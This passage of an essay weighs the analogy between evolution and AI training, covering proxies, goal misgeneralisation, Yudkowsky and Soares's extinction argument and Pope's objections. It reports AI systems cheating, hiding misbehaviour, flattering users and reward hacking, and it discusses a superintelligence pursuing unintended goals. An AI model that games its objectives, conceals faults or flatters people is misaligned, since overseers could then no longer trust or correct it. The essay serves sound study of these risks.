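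These differences make people less likely than a simple program to pursue a single proxy without limit. But satiation also depends on proxies, and soft food can weaken it. The contrast also doesn't hold for AI systems in general, because a developer can combine several objectives or cap the reward for any of them.

Learning from consequences helps only if the learner can still change and the damage is reversible. The sphere program followed the wrong guide despite the negative reward because it had learned to follow guides and didn't revise this during the test. The tree program kept learning and recovered. But when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it still cut down every tree, and no later learning could bring them back.

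Reflection is the hardest of these abilities to compare. A person who regrets eating a packet of crisps is judging the urge by another standard they hold. A language model that can discuss whether an action breaks the rules may still break them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour.

### Ice cream, sucralose and superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison with evolution central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would probably pursue goals its makers never intended, and that human extinction would follow as a side effect.

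This version of the comparison changes the first mapping slightly. Selection "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes, so the training objective was correct by definition, but it produced desires that used to correlate with that objective. Evolved reward is therefore the goal the system learned rather than a flawed specification, as it was in the first mapping. This makes the argument one about goal misgeneralisation on a large scale.

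*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, explains why selection would produce such desires. A squirrel hoards nuts without understanding winter, because a compulsion to hoard was much easier to evolve than a plan. Similarly, it was easier for genes to link the taste of sugar to an existing reward than to encode a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training also selects whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. They suspect this has already given chatbots a drive to flatter users, though developers wanted them to help.

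*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the claim that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception from the conditions in which people evolved. The book imagines aliens who know that humans evolved to seek fat, sugar and salt. According to *And it was surprisingly good*, these aliens would predict that we want bear fat with honey and salt flakes.

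The discussion of *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes to prove a point* includes ratings from six volunteers at a gathering who tasted both the bear fat and ice cream. Both foods averaged 8.5. Three people preferred the ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equally. Such a small, informal test proves very little, but the aliens' guess was not obviously bad.

One commenter argued that the aliens could have done better by asking which foods are easy to farm and digest, which would point to cream and plant sugar. Others replied that this is easy to say in hindsight, and that ice cream sells in shops while bear fat does not. Both sides are partly right. The evidence on fat and carbohydrate suggests that the aliens could have predicted the general kind of food, but not the exact product, which depends on farming, freezers and trade.

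For AI safety, predicting the general kind of failure may matter most. A developer who can predict that a chatbot will drift towards flattery can test for it without knowing the exact wording. But a rough prediction won't help if it leaves out something vital.

The food examples are also better evidence that a proxy can separate from its goal than that this causes harm. The supplement says that eating only the tastiest foods now makes it harder to find a mate and have children, but doesn't measure this. Forde's participants ate more of a diet they liked no better, so taste may not be the main problem. Sucralose is an odder example, because *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that it moves people closer to evolution's "goals", since too much sugar damages health and fertility. The trials give modest support to the health claim, since sweeteners seem to help a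 little when they replace sugar, but they didn't measure whether anyone had more children.

### Is selection a good model of training?

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison itself. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly addresses the idea that AI abilities will suddenly outpace their designers' control, but his objection applies more widely.

Evolution works on two levels. Each animal learns throughout its life and loses almost everything it learned when it dies, while selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Pope estimates that a human brain, at two updates a second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes. Most AI training has no such split. It uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each of a network's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts them all directly.

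Pope argues that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised, which he considers obviously dangerous.

According to a discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he also argues that evolution could not punish people for wanting ice cream because none existed in ancestral environments, while AI developers can penalise behaviour they don't want.

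This reply works for any failure that developers have thought of or noticed, but less well for options that don't exist yet, the AI system's equivalent of ice cream. Once such a failure appears, developers can correct it by retraining the system, much faster than selection could, provided they detect it and can still intervene. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, but says it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer, because the model might have learned to hide them.

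In one defense of the analogy, *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman points out that under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness. On that view, gradient descent is a far more efficient way to calculate the same update. This shows that the two update rules are mathematically similar, but Pope's complaint is that they update different things, since selection changes genes that build a learner, while gradient descent changes the learner itself.

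Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so selection had to find compact solutions. They think this is partly why some people are genuinely honest. Genes couldn't encode a complete guide to lying, and real honesty was a simple way to seem honest. A model trained by gradient descent can store far more patterns, so training depends less on simple solutions and could produce a system that only seems friendly.

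That reply is coherent, but nobody has tested it on people or AI systems. It also changes the role of the analogy. If a difference from evolution can make AI safer on Pope's account and more dangerous on theirs, we can't tell from evolution alone which to expect.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, proposes a closer comparison. A breeder has a purpose, watches the results and chooses which animals reproduce, so the objection that natural selection has no purpose doesn't apply. But a breeder may still select on a proxy. One who wants gentle dogs and breeds those that bark least may end up with quiet dogs that bite.

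### Which conclusions need the analogy

The evidence that AI systems game their objectives does not depend on studies of supernormal stimuli in animals or claims about evolutionary mismatch in humans. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues built the proxies by hand, so five in nine is not a general rate. But their results and METR's show that reward hacking occurs both in small experiments and in a widely used model. Shah's experiments also show that a program can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback.

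The claim that a superintelligent AI would want something alien and disastrous goes well beyond those findings. A program that collects too many shields doesn't show what a far more capable system would pursue, or whether its developers would notice in time. Evolution matters more to this claim because it is the only process known to have produced minds as general as ours, and those minds care about many things besides fitness. But evolution is a single example, and it differs from AI training, where designers can inspect, test and retrain what they build. It shows that an optimiser can produce a mind that doesn't share the optimiser's criterion of success, but not how likely this is under those conditions.

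The analogy gives even less support for drawing conclusions about people from AI systems. A chatbot learning to flatter its raters is not evidence that sweetness makes people overeat or that pornography displaces partners.
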